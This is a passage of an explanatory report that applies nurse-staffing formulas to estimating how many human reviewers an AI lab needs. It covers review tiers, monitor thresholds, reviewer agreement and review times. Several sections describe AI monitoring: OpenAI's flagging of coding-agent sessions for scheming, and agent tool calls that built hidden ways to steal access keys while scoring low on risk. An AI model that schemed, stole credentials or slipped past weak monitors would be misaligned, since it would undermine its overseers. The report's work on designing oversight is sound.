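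With 20 days, the estimate is typically accurate to within about 1.5 posts either way. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of days, so a hospital has to classify patients on four times as many days to halve it. Going from 20 days to 40 is probably worth the effort on most wards, but the gains after that are small.

With a 20-day sample, the error averaged 4.1 per cent of the establishment in either direction, and ranged from 0.6 to 13.5 per cent between wards. For the example ward, 4.1 per cent is 1.7 posts and 13.5 per cent is 5.6 posts. Both are small compared with the 29-post gap between the five systems' highest and lowest estimates, and sampling more days does not narrow that gap.

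Many hospitals now classify their patients every day. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that these hospitals could replace the twice-yearly exercise with a moving average and revise the establishment when the average shifts by more than chance would explain. A lab could do this from the start, since its systems can log every output. It would then know its past volume almost exactly, and most of the uncertainty would be about how many minutes a review takes and what counts as an adequate review.

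### Whether the recommended number is enough

The same study tested the tool against the opinions of the nurses in charge, who answered three yes-or-no questions about the previous shift: whether there were enough staff to provide quality care, whether understaffing left necessary care undone, and whether it caused staff to miss breaks. The researchers compared the answers with the gap between the hours the tool required and the hours staff worked. For the question about quality, they had data from 22,364 unit-days (a unit-day is one ward on one day).

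For each hour per patient day that registered nurse staffing fell below the requirement, the odds that nurses reported "enough staff" were 11 per cent lower, and the odds that they reported care left undone were 14 per cent higher. (The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.) Shortfalls of nursing assistants had similar effects. The tool therefore measures something that nurses notice on the ward.

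But the link is weak. On the average ward, nurses reported enough staff on 78 per cent of shifts, and odds 11 per cent lower would reduce that to about 76 per cent. Yet on a ward with 28 patients, one hour per patient day is 28 hours of nursing, or more than three eight-hour shifts. Nurses may cope with such gaps better than the tool implies, or the classifications and the answers may both be rough. Griffiths and colleagues found that staff on several wards had entered yes and no the wrong way round. They corrected these answers but note that any less systematic mistakes would make the link look weaker than it is.

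If the recommended level were sufficient, extra nurses would make a large difference on a ward below it and very little on a ward above it, so a graph of nurses' answers against staffing would flatten out at that level. The researchers looked for such a bend and found none. Reports of adequate staffing kept improving at about the same rate above the recommended level as below it, so the answers don't show that the tool's recommendation is the point where a ward has enough nurses.

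The tool also suits some wards better than others. At the same shortfall, the odds of an "enough staff" report were 46 per cent lower on surgical wards than on medical or mixed ones. This may be because surgical nurses spend time arranging transport and escorting patients, which acuity and dependency do not capture. The one specialist cancer hospital in the study provided 10.5 hours per patient day, while the tool called for 7.0. The data are not enough to tell whether the hospital staffed generously or the tool underestimates the care that cancer patients need.

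### Staffing and deaths

Death rates can test a formula without relying on anyone's opinion of the staffing. *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues, 2011) studied 197,961 admissions to an American teaching hospital that used a commercial classification system to set a staffing target for every shift. On 16 per cent of shifts, registered nurses' combined hours were at least eight below the target. Each such shift that a patient went through raised the hazard of death (the rate at which patients die at a given point in their stay) by 2 per cent. Each shift with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges raised it by 4 per cent, probably because the targets allowed too little time for this work.

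The Safer Nursing Care Tool has had a similar test in one English hospital trust. Griffiths and colleagues, citing *Nurse staffing levels, missed vital signs and mortality in hospitals* (Griffiths, Ball and Bloor, 2018), report that the hazard of death was 9 per cent higher when registered-nurse staffing was below the level planned with the tool. The relationship was again a straight line, with no bend at the recommended level. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* (Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues, 2018) compared staffing in the same trust with each ward's own average and found that the hazard rose by 3 per cent for each day of staffing below that average. The averages were close to the levels planned with the tool, so this comparison also tests the tool indirectly.

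RAFAELA is the only one of these systems meant to identify an optimal workload. A year-long study of 36 units in four Finnish hospitals found that the risk of death was 43 per cent higher when the workload was above the optimal level, according to PSQH's *Study Finds Overworked Nurses Can Lead to 40% Increase in Patient Death*. Below that level, the risks of death and of safety incidents were 15 to 27 per cent lower. If the level were really optimal, patients should not benefit this much from a lighter workload. The level comes from nurses' own ratings, so it may reflect the workload they had learned to tolerate.

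Recent studies cover more hospitals, but most do not test a formula. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (Saville, Jones and colleagues, 2025) followed 626,313 patients in four English trusts. Each day of below-average registered-nurse staffing in the first five days of a stay raised the hazard of death by 8 per cent. *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2026) analysed 77,289 admissions to nine Japanese hospitals. The odds of death were 22 per cent higher for patients whose average staffing was below their ward's median for the year. When the researchers matched similar patients, 3.1 per cent of the understaffed group died, compared with 2.8 per cent of the others. Low staffing in the evening and at night made no clear difference to deaths.

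Both studies compare a ward with itself, which avoids confusing busy wards with badly staffed ones. But a ward that has been short of nurses for years has a low median, so half its days still count as adequately staffed. Morioka and colleagues acknowledge this and say the optimal level is unknown. Saville and colleagues used the ward average only because they had no consistent record of planned staffing. When they set the threshold for registered nurses above the average, the effects were larger, which suggests that the usual level was too low.

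One recent study did find a level beyond which more nurses stopped helping. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* (Juvé-Udina, Adamuz and colleagues, 2025) used a classification system to calculate how many registered-nurse hours 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals required. Patients required an average of 4.5 hours a day, but only 2.6 were available. Those who had more than 90 per cent of their required hours were 59 per cent less likely to die in hospital than the rest. Death rates were lowest among patients who had between 75 and 125 per cent of the required hours, so on the face of it the system's requirement was about right.

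The researchers chose the 90 per cent threshold after looking at the death rates in the same data, which tends to exaggerate the difference. They also appear to have divided the nursing hours available on a ward by the hours each patient required. A sicker patient would then have lower coverage than a neighbour on the same ward, and would be more likely to die however many nurses were on duty. The analysis adjusted for age, reason for admission and several other factors, but apparently not for severity of illness. These hospitals were also very thinly staffed, averaging 10.5 patients per nurse on ordinary wards, so the results may not apply to better-staffed hospitals.

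None of these studies is an experiment, and their results vary. In the systematic review *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*, seven of twelve studies linked more registered nurses to fewer deaths, and the effects were typically small. Still, having too few nurses very likely harms patients. There is much better evidence that more nurses save lives than that any formula identifies how many are enough.

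### Formulas and professional judgement

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence for choosing one tool over another, or for choosing a tool over the judgement of experienced nurses. Where hospitals improved after adopting a tool, they had usually also added staff. In three Australian hospitals, for example, death rates fell after minimum nursing hours were introduced for each type of ward, but the number of nurses had also risen. Hiring the same number of extra nurses without using a tool might have achieved as much.

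Supporters of the tools can reply that the scores track workload, and that this is useful in itself. Junttila, Koivu and colleagues, in *Hospital mortality and optimality of nursing workload*, conclude that RAFAELA can predict hospital deaths. Hong, Chung and Jo (2023), in *Relationships between Alternative Nurse Staffing Level Measurements and Nurses' Perceptions*, studied six wards of a Korean hospital over four weeks. They compared how well three measures of workload, each combined with a few other facts about the day, explained nurses' ratings of staffing, fatigue and quality of care. Models using the number of patients per nurse explained 14 to 18 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while models using measures that took account of patients' needs explained 19 to 31 per cent.

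Classifying patients therefore adds information, though even the best model left more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Classification may also have no advantage over a simple count when the outcome is patient safety. In the Finnish study of 36 units, RAFAELA's workload measure was not clearly better than the number of patients per nurse, according to Griffiths and colleagues.

Professional judgement has been described as the nearest thing to a gold standard, and new evidence supports taking it seriously. McHugh, Lasater and colleagues (2026) measured staffing in 941 American hospitals by asking nurses whether their workload was safe (*Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*). In for-profit hospitals, 71 per cent of nurses said that staffing was not safe, against 54 per cent in non-profit ones. Death rates were also higher in for-profit hospitals, and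 the researchers estimated that the difference in staffing accounted for 45 per cent of the gap among surgical patients and 40 per cent among medical patients. These estimates assume that no unmeasured difference between the hospitals affected both the nurses' answers and the deaths.

Judgement can account for things a formula leaves out, such as a ward's layout or a run of inexperienced staff. But it tends to follow past staffing, and comparing wards may make this worse. Allen, Strange and colleagues warn in *How can we optimise nurse staffing systems?* that such comparisons can push staffing down towards the norm. Of the ten widely used systems they studied, five set staffing by combining workload data, patient outcomes and professional judgement. Two more, including RAFAELA, rely mainly on judgement. Few health systems leave the decision to a formula alone.

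A lab should expect no more accuracy from its own formula. If the formula shows that this month's outputs need 30 per cent more reviewer-hours than last month's, or that one team carries twice the load of another, the comparison is probably sound as long as the lab has kept its tiers and minutes the same. An error that inflates every estimate by the same proportion cancels out of such comparisons but still inflates the number of people to hire, on which the five nursing systems differed by two-thirds. To find out whether it has enough reviewers, a lab needs evidence about the errors they miss. Unlike a hospital, it can get some by planting known faults among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch.

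## Sorting AI outputs into tiers for review

Nurse-staffing formulas start with nurses sorting patients into classes. A lab has to sort its AI outputs into review tiers in the same way, but it must first decide what counts as one output. On a ward the unit is the patient, but an AI agent's work can be divided in several ways, and the choice affects both what reviewers can notice and how many reviewers the lab appears to need.

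### Choosing the unit

A lab could classify single tool calls (such as running a command or sending an email), messages, whole agent sessions or changes to its code. For approval, it has to classify the specific action awaiting approval. Software teams often classify code changes, because they already approve them one at a time. For investigation and random checks, classifying whole sessions is usually better, because steps that look harmless separately can do harm together. For example, if an agent reads a customer's file and later posts text on a public website, a reviewer has to see both steps to tell whether the agent leaked the file.

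Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses both individual tool calls and whole sessions. Anthropic could not reliably link its outside customers' tool calls into sessions, so it analysed nearly a million calls, from a wide range of agents, one by one. It could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent. A lab that reviews its own agents normally has the full sessions.

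Sessions vary enormously in size. In Claude Code, a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. In early 2026 the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than 40 minutes. A lab may therefore want a separate tier for very long sessions, or a rule for dividing them.

The lab has to use the same unit for both the volume and the minutes in the basic equation. If a typical session contains 200 tool calls and takes ten minutes to review, a lab that counts calls but multiplies by the minutes per session will overestimate its reviewer-hours 200-fold.

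### Features that set the tier

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people cannot approve every action when an agent takes many in sequence. It recommends matching oversight to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Reversibility is probably the most useful of these for a lab, because reviewers can check an action later if its mistakes can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls it studied were irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, but that is still 8,000 in every million calls.

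Two related features are reach (how many people or systems a fault could affect) and the permissions the agent used. An agent that can only read files is less dangerous than one that can change them or spend money. But the tool's name is not enough to set the tier. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on when small AI models should hand over to larger ones, points out that two calls to the same tool may belong in different tiers. For example, the same command may delete a few selected records or all of them.

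Novelty matters because a lab's past experience may not apply to a new kind of task or a new model. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), the interviewer, a software developer, describes knowing which jobs one model will get right, then having to rebuild that trust when the next model arrives. The Claude Code team reruns its full set of tests on each new model. A lab could also move a new model's outputs up a tier until it has a record of the model's faults.

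The system's stated confidence is the least dependable feature for sorting outputs, though it is the most tempting because it takes almost no effort to collect. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, the share of answers that fell below the confidence threshold varied greatly with the set-up. Checking whether several set-ups agree is not a safe substitute. All eight gave the same topic for about three-quarters of the questions, but human coders had chosen a different topic for 191 of these, or roughly one in five. Stated confidence may be a good reason to move an output up a tier when it is low, but it is a poor reason to move one down.

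### Three ways to build the tiers

A lab can use these features to build its tiers from typical profiles, scored indicators or listed actions. Typical profiles resemble the hospital tools that match a patient to a described class, and scored indicators resemble those that add up points.

A typical profile describes the sort of system or output that belongs in each tier, and someone picks the closest match. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) provides four profiles for coding assistants. A tool that only suggests code is expected to fall in the lowest of three tiers, and an agent connected to live systems in the highest. Profiles are quick to use and easy to explain, but they rate the system as a whole. An agent in the highest tier may mostly read files, and a lab that reviewed all of that work closely would waste much of its reviewers' time.

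ARC itself relies mainly on scored indicators. It rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve features, including reversibility, reach and the sensitivity of its data. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, so that averaging doesn't hide a serious risk. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s averages only 1.17. In one example, a system that advises people on decisions averages 1.42 but is placed in the top tier because it may handle regulated data.

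The price of this rule is a crowded top tier. Of the seven example systems that Liu and colleagues score, four are in the top tier and none in the lowest. The more features a lab scores, the worse the crowding gets. If each of twelve features had a 10 per cent chance of scoring 3, independently of the others, the share of outputs in the top tier would be

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72$$

Real features tend to occur together, so the share would be lower, but a lab that adds a feature to be safe may still add a lot of review. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also depend on who gives them. Under their framework, the profile of the tool that only suggests code points to the lowest tier, but its scores put it in the middle one.

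Software can do the scoring, but the scores need careful interpretation. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10, using general judgement rather than fixed criteria for each level, and treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as exact measurements. A group of calls that built hidden ways to steal access keys, many of them probably tests, averaged only 6.0. A lab that chose a cutoff of 7 because it seemed high, and sent only calls above it to a person, might miss calls like these.

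The remaining method is to list the actions that need each kind of review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) allows and logs low-risk reading, has software check medium-risk operations, and requires the owner's renewed approval for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. Software can apply such a list before the action happens, with the same result every time and little room for argument about what a word like "moderate" means. But the list can't cover actions nobody thought of, or harm from a combination of permitted steps.

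For approval, a list is the best starting point. For investigation, a lab could give each session the tier of its riskiest action, much as ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member. A monitor could then raise the tier if the session as a whole looks suspicious. It should not be able to lower the tier, because a payment is just as hard to undo when the session looks normal.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

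OpenAI has published the most complete figures on sorting by severity. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company's software checked tens of millions of internal coding-agent sessions over five months. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of it ending, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts the teams that investigate. About 1,000 sessions received moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests. No real session received the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as scheming, where an agent covertly pursues its own aims.

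OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 45 a week. If each took an hour to investigate, slightly more than one full-time reviewer could handle them all. The alerts amount to at most one session in 10,000, whereas Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. Anthropic's rate covers every flag and OpenAI's only those of moderate severity, so the two are not directly comparable, but they illustrate how much the workload depends on the severity threshold a lab sets for review. The 30-minute figure measures the software's delay, so a lab can't use it to decide how fast its investigators must respond.

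Anthropic's Claude Code team sorts code changes by the part of the product they affect. Cat Wu, who works on the team, told Willison that each critical part has a code owner, a named person who reviews every change to it by hand. An automated reviewer checks all changes, and for the "outer layers" of the product it increasingly does the whole review. At first, people reviewed every change. Over more than six months, the team ended human review of particular files once the automated reviewer was, by Wu's account, catching every issue in them. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the tests the automated reviewer must pass.

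This order is sensible because the team had evidence from human review before it moved a file to a lower tier. But that evidence goes out of date. Once people stop reading changes to a file, nobody compares the software's results with a human reviewer's, and the team learns of a missed fault only if it causes a noticeable incident.

### The tier that nobody reads

Hospitals can usually catch the mistake when they place a patient in too low a class. Even a patient in the lowest class of the Safer Nursing Care Tool receives several hours of nursing a day, and a nurse who finds the patient worse than expected can change the class at the next count. In contrast, a lab's reviewers may never see an output in the lowest tier. At OpenAI, people see only the sessions that software flags as problematic.

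The closest hospital parallel is the sorting of patients' messages. Healthcare Brew (2024) reports a test of an AI system at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care provider, in which physicians never saw nearly 32 per cent of the messages. Someone else usually read them. Hwang (2024) explains in *Risky Business*, an article in the magazine of the union National Nurses United, that the diverted messages went to a medical assistant, who decided whether a nurse should see them. One nurse objected that medical assistants are not trained to make that decision.

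A very large tier can contain many faulty outputs even if faults are rare. Suppose a lab sorts a million outputs, putting 980,000 in its lowest tier and 20,000 in higher tiers. If one in 1,000 outputs in the lowest tier and one in 50 in the higher tiers have a serious fault, the lowest tier contains 980 faulty outputs and the higher tiers contain 400.

To find faulty or misplaced outputs in the lowest tier, the lab draws a random sample from it and mixes in outputs from other tiers, so that reviewers don't know which tier an output came from and don't assume it has no faults. Reviewers assign each output a tier and look for faults. The lab then uses the results to estimate how many outputs in the whole lowest tier are faulty or belong in a higher one. When a reviewer finds an output in the wrong tier, the lab should look for the rule that put it there, since the same rule has probably misplaced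 others.

One objection to random checks is privacy. OpenAI argues that passing on only suspicious sessions limits how much of its staff's work other people read. Random checks reduce that privacy, but only a little if the sample is small and names are removed.

The random check also guards against outputs drifting into tiers with less review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that software could learn from users' behaviour when to ask for approval. For example, it could stop asking about web searches if a user always approves them. That is harmless for web searches, but a tired user may approve everything. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not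 just stopped paying attention. Still, reviewers cannot tell from a history of approvals whether a user acted out of justified trust or habit. The *Singapore Consensus* would relax approval only when agents have demonstrated their reliability, and a random check is one way to collect that evidence.

### Whether two people choose the same tier

If two reviewers sort the same output into different tiers, the volume in each tier depends partly on who did the sorting. Nursing researchers test for this with parallel classification, in which two or more people classify the same patients independently. Flo, Landmark and colleagues (2018), in *Using a new interrater reliability method*, collected 2,010 such classifications in Norwegian home care. In a study of surgical patients, *The Criterion Validity, Reliability, and Feasibility of an Instrument*, the minimum acceptable agreement was 70 per cent,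 and pairs of nurses agreed on 100 per cent of classifications before the operation, 72 per cent during it and 78 per cent afterwards.

Some of this agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where *P*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each class. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In *Evaluating Pressure Ulcer Risk With PURPOSE T in Acute Care*, registered nurses and assistant nurses sorted 112 patients into three classes by their risk of bedsores. They agreed on 92, or about 82 per cent. Chance would have produced about 35 per cent, so kappa was a little over 0.7, which is good.

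In nine of the other 20 disagreements, the assistant classed the patient as "not at risk" and the registered nurse chose a higher-risk class. A lab should count such cases separately, because an output that one reviewer wrongly puts in the lowest tier may get no further review, while one placed too high only takes some extra time.

Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly everything belongs in one tier, as it usually will in a lab. Suppose two reviewers sort 1,000 outputs and each puts ten in the upper tier. If they choose entirely different outputs, they still agree on 980, or 98 per cent, yet kappa is −0.01. If they have five of the ten in common, agreement rises only to 99 per cent, but kappa rises to 0.49. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of rule-breaking by coding agents, compared AI judges with people and found that kappa fell below zero for rare violations despite high overall agreement,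 which it attributes largely to the statistic. For a lab, however, a low kappa can indicate a real problem, because the few upper-tier outputs are the ones that matter. It is better to test reviewers on a sample with a higher proportion of risky outputs and to report, among the outputs that at least one reviewer put in the upper tier, the share that both put there.

How closely reviewers agree about AI agents' work varies widely with the question they are asked. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same instructions to mark where someone should have intervened in 56 agent actions. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions respectively, but no single action was marked by all three. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.18 to 0.35 between pairs. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts agreed much more closely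 when they labelled 198 outputs of phone-using agents as safe, unsafe or failed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their kappa was 0.69 to 0.85.

Much of the difference probably comes from what reviewers have to judge. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe agent sessions. Their labels for the kind of harm matched the final labels 84.7 per cent of the time on average, but one student's labels for how the failure came about matched only 60 per cent of the time. A lab should therefore define its tiers by what could be harmed and whether anyone could undo the harm, and leave causes to the investigation. It should also use few tiers, because the three AI models that labelled agents' behaviour for *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) agreed less on the finer categories than on the broad ones.

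If software sorts the outputs, the lab can check its consistency by running the same case several times. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does this with the classifier that allows or blocks its agents' actions. If the classifier allows a case six times and blocks it four times, the company usually concludes that its instructions to the classifier were too vague. But software can be consistently wrong, so a lab also needs to compare its decisions with people's.

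The California Code of Regulations' *Patient Classification System* (1996) requires hospitals to have a method for validating the reliability of the system they use to classify patients, on every unit and shift, and to test at least once a year how much care each class of patient needs. A lab could adopt the same schedule, and test again whenever it introduces a new model.

### Who gains from a low score

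Tests of agreement rely on people trying to sort correctly. But a hospital can save money by putting patients in lower classes, because it then needs fewer nurses. The dispute over automated acuity scores in the United States is largely about whether this incentive affects the scores.

In early 2024 National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 of its members. Half said their employer used software to work out patients' acuity from their electronic records and predict the nursing hours they would need. Of those, 69 per cent said the software's scores did not match their own assessments. This does not show how often the scores were too low, and the respondents belong to a union that campaigns for more nurses.

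The nurses Hwang interviewed mainly complain that the software puts patients in too low a class. It reads the records every four to five hours to predict staffing for the next shift, but busy nurses often write up their care late. A short-staffed ward can therefore look less busy than it is and be given too few nurses again. The software also leaves out work, such as preparing and double-checking a child's chemotherapy before the child arrives. Craig Cedotal, a children's cancer nurse at Kaiser, called its result "a snapshot of what we've done" and not a reflection of what the ward needs. Castillo, the union's executive director, said in a statement to a US Senate forum that such systems make inaccurate decisions "with the goal of lowering labor costs".

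The hospitals reject this. In Becker's Hospital Review's *'I don't ever trust Epic to be correct'*, Kaiser said that "AI does not replace human assessment". In its *KP-CNA Bargaining Update #15*, issued during contract negotiations, Kaiser said that the new software "accurately reflects the care provided". It offered nurses paid time to discuss the system and said it would consider whether an oversight committee was needed. Kaiser's defence and Cedotal's complaint could both be true, because software can record the care provided perfectly and still underestimate the care needed. Simborg raised the same objection to timing studies in 1976.

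Nurses at Keck Medicine, a hospital group in Los Angeles, found a new acuity system less transparent than the old one, which had let them add reasons for a higher score. They were preparing to picket when management issued a memo confirming that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on nursing hours. Keck told Becker's that the software helps inform the score but a nurse's assessment ultimately determines it.

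*HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reports staffing concerns about Timpani, a tool the hospital company HCA developed to forecast staffing needs and plan shifts. HCA uses it at nearly 80 hospitals, and the AMA's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* presents it as a way to support the workforce. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) argues that hospitals are adopting such tools haphazardly, putting nurses and patients at significant risk.

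A lab has the same incentive, and fewer people are in a position to object. Suppose it produces 100,000 outputs a week, puts 2 per cent in its top tier, and has a person spend 30 minutes reviewing each output in that tier. The reviews take 1,000 hours a week. A small change to the tier rules that moves half of these outputs to a tier nobody reads would save 500 hours a week, or about 13 full-time reviewers. Reviewers would also find fewer faults, which could look like evidence that the change was safe. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because managers notice the hours spent on review but not the faults in outputs that no one read.

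A safety team may also make the opposite error and put outputs in a higher tier than they need, to avoid blame or to justify its own budget. Besides raising costs, this weakens review, because reviewers who receive too many requests for approval begin to grant them mechanically.

A lab can reduce both pressures by separating the people who set the tiers from those who pay for the reviewers or are waiting to release a product. As at Keck, reviewers should be able to move an output to a higher tier without a manager's permission. Each change to the rules should come with a written estimate of the reviewer-hours it adds or saves, followed by a random check of the outputs it moved to a lower tier. Someone outside both groups should run that check, because the lab may have to hire more people as a result.

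## Measuring how long a review takes

Once a lab has sorted its outputs into tiers, it needs a time standard for each tier, meaning the number of minutes a review takes when done to the required depth. This time is the *m* in the basic equation. Hospitals get their times by watching nurses, sampling their activity, having them keep records or asking experts, and each method has its own bias.

### Ways to time the work

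In direct observation, someone follows a nurse with a stopwatch and records when each task starts and ends. *How do we use the time?*, a study of psychiatric nurses, explains that observing a whole shift is useful because nurses may leave tasks such as documentation until the end. The main risk is the Hawthorne effect, in which people work differently when they know someone is watching, though they may get used to the observer over a long shift. A reviewer under observation would probably read more thoroughly than usual. This would distort a study of normal behaviour, but the recorded times may be closer to how long a proper review takes.

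Activity sampling takes less effort. An observer notes what each person is doing at intervals, such as the ten-minute rounds that *Mapping nurses’ activities in surgical hospital wards* describes. The share of notes that show an activity is an estimate of the share of time it takes. The average time per item is then

$$m = \frac{p\,T}{k}$$

where *p* is the share of observations that find people doing the activity, *T* is the total minutes they worked and *k* is the number of items they finished. Suppose that reviewers work 300 hours in a week, that 60 per cent of 400 random checks find them reviewing, and that they finish 900 reviews. The average is 12 minutes per review, give or take about one minute. But the method gives only an average. It can't show whether most reviews took 12 minutes, or half took two minutes and half took 22.

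In self-recording, staff note their own work. Ampt, Westbrook and colleagues (*A comparison of self-reported and observational work sampling techniques*, 2007) had nine nurses in an Australian hospital record what they were doing at random reminders, and later had observers sample nurses' work in a similar way. Documentation made up 19 per cent of the nurses' own records but only 8 per cent of the observers'. The two studies ran at different times, so part of the gap may be a real change in the work. The observers had feared that nurses would behave differently when watched (the Hawthorne effect), but found no sign of it.

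Burke et al. (2000) observed eight nurses for five shifts each and then had them record their own activities for the next five (*A comparison of time-and-motion and self-reporting methods of work measurement*). Both methods gave similar total times for each category of work, but the nurses recorded fewer separate activities than the observers did, so the average activity appeared longer. The same would happen if a reviewer checked three outputs in half an hour and logged one 30-minute review. A lab can avoid this by taking the total hours from reviewers' records and the number of reviews from its software.

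Expert consensus replaces measurement with an agreed estimate. *The design of an estimation norm to assess nurses required*, a study of Iranian hospitals, used 49 focus groups in which 291 nurses set a standard time for each part of their work. Twenty nurses then checked these times with stopwatches, measuring each part three times. Many systems omit this check. Griffiths and colleagues note that tools that look objective often use times based wholly or partly on expert opinion. If past staffing shapes nurses' views of how many staff they need, it probably also shapes their views of how many minutes they need. Still, consensus may be the only way to start for a kind of review that nobody has yet done properly.

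Reviewing AI output is hard to observe because much of it is silent reading. Software can log when a reviewer opens and closes an output, but the logged time includes any phone call taken while the output is open and omits time spent asking a colleague about it afterwards. A lab could log every review this way and observe or interview a few reviewers to correct the figures.

The lab also has to decide what counts as part of a review. Bao, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Nursing Workload in Systemic Anti‐Cancer Therapy Day Units*, examined 20 studies and found that the studies largely left out work unrelated to a particular patient, such as meetings and coaching new nurses. In a lab, writing up a fault is the work most easily overlooked, and it belongs in the minutes per review. If the lab counts it neither there nor in the allowance for meetings and training, it will hire too few people.

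### How much a single task varies

The same routine nursing task can take very different amounts of time. Belgian researchers found a fivefold range across the middle half of times for settling a bedridden patient. Their estimate for partly helping a patient to wash in bed had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.6 to 21.2 minutes. Griffiths and colleagues attribute the width of that interval more to real variation in the task than to a small sample.

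*Scope of Nursing Care in Polish Intensive Care Units* gives the spread of times for many tasks. The standard deviation, in the last column, measures how far times typically lie from the mean.

| Task | Times observed | Mean (seconds) | Median (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring blood pressure | 250 | 41 | 34 | 31 |
| Clearing mucus from the airways | 357 | 23 | 14 | 92 |
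| Changing a patient's position | 221 | 365 | 240 | 430 |
| Washing a patient's whole body | 52 | 785 | 578 | 581 |

The means are higher than the medians because a few cases took very long. A planner should use the mean, since total hours are the number of tasks multiplied by the mean time. A hospital that used the median would allow a third less time than it needs for changing patients' positions. For the same reason, a lab should not discard its longest reviews as outliers unless the time was recorded incorrectly.

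A ward can cope with this variation because long and short tasks partly cancel out. If *c* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the times of *n* tasks are independent of each other, then

$$\text{relative spread of the total} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For changing a patient's position, *c* is about 1.18, so the time for one change is hard to predict. If the times are independent, the total for 100 changes has a relative spread of only 12 per cent. On a real ward they may not be independent, because one difficult morning can slow every task.

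### The parts of a review

A single figure for review time combines different tasks, which Naito divides into three parts. The first is triage, in which the reviewer works out what kind of statement an output contains, because a fact has to be true, an inference plausible and a calculation correct. The reviewer then judges the content by the standard for that kind of statement, and finally acts on the judgement, for example by writing a reasoned rejection or a software patch.

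Naito argues that of triage, judging and response, only judging is under pressure to shrink as models improve, largely because reviewers check less when errors are rare. Triage is still needed because a general-purpose model can produce any kind of statement. The response is also still needed, and in Naito's account it grows with the number of outputs an institution accepts. For example, a hospital that accepts more AI diagnoses has more treatment plans to revise.

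This fits written reports better than agent sessions. An agent's log usually names the tool behind each action, so software can do some of the triage by marking which steps sent a message or changed a file. The response also works differently when the purpose of review is to find faults. Approving a sound action may take one click, and most of the work follows the discovery of a faulty one. For this kind of review, the average time is roughly

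$$m = a + b + f c$$

where *a* is the minutes for triage, *b* the minutes for judging, *f* the share of outputs that the reviewer finds faulty and *c* now stands for the minutes needed to deal with a fault.

Suppose triage takes 3 minutes, judging takes 10, and dealing with a fault takes 60. If 5 per cent of outputs are faulty, the average review takes 16 minutes. If a better model halves the fault rate, the average falls to 14.5 minutes, only 9 per cent less, because reviewers still have to read every output in the sample to find the faulty ones. If the logged average falls to 9 minutes, reviewers have probably started to read less carefully, and the lab should not make 9 minutes its new standard.

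### Published times for comparable work

The closest large-scale equivalent to reviewing an AI's work is content moderation, in which people decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many moderators they employ and how much they remove. Social Media Today reports that in the first half of 2026 TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU and removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1 per cent of them without human review. The remaining 6.1 million or so removals come to about 13 per moderator per working day, or an average of 34 minutes of moderator time per removal in a 7.5-hour day.

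That figure is useless as a review time because it ignores the videos that moderators watched and left up. The counts are also unreliable. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the EU's public database and found substantial inconsistencies for all of them. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative to enforce its terms, but the database listed 169 million.

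Moderators describe a much faster pace. For *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 TikTok data workers in London, with support from a trade union. Moderators said their target was first 1,000 videos a day and later 172 an hour, or 21 seconds each. They mostly watched at double speed. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators in India routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds each.

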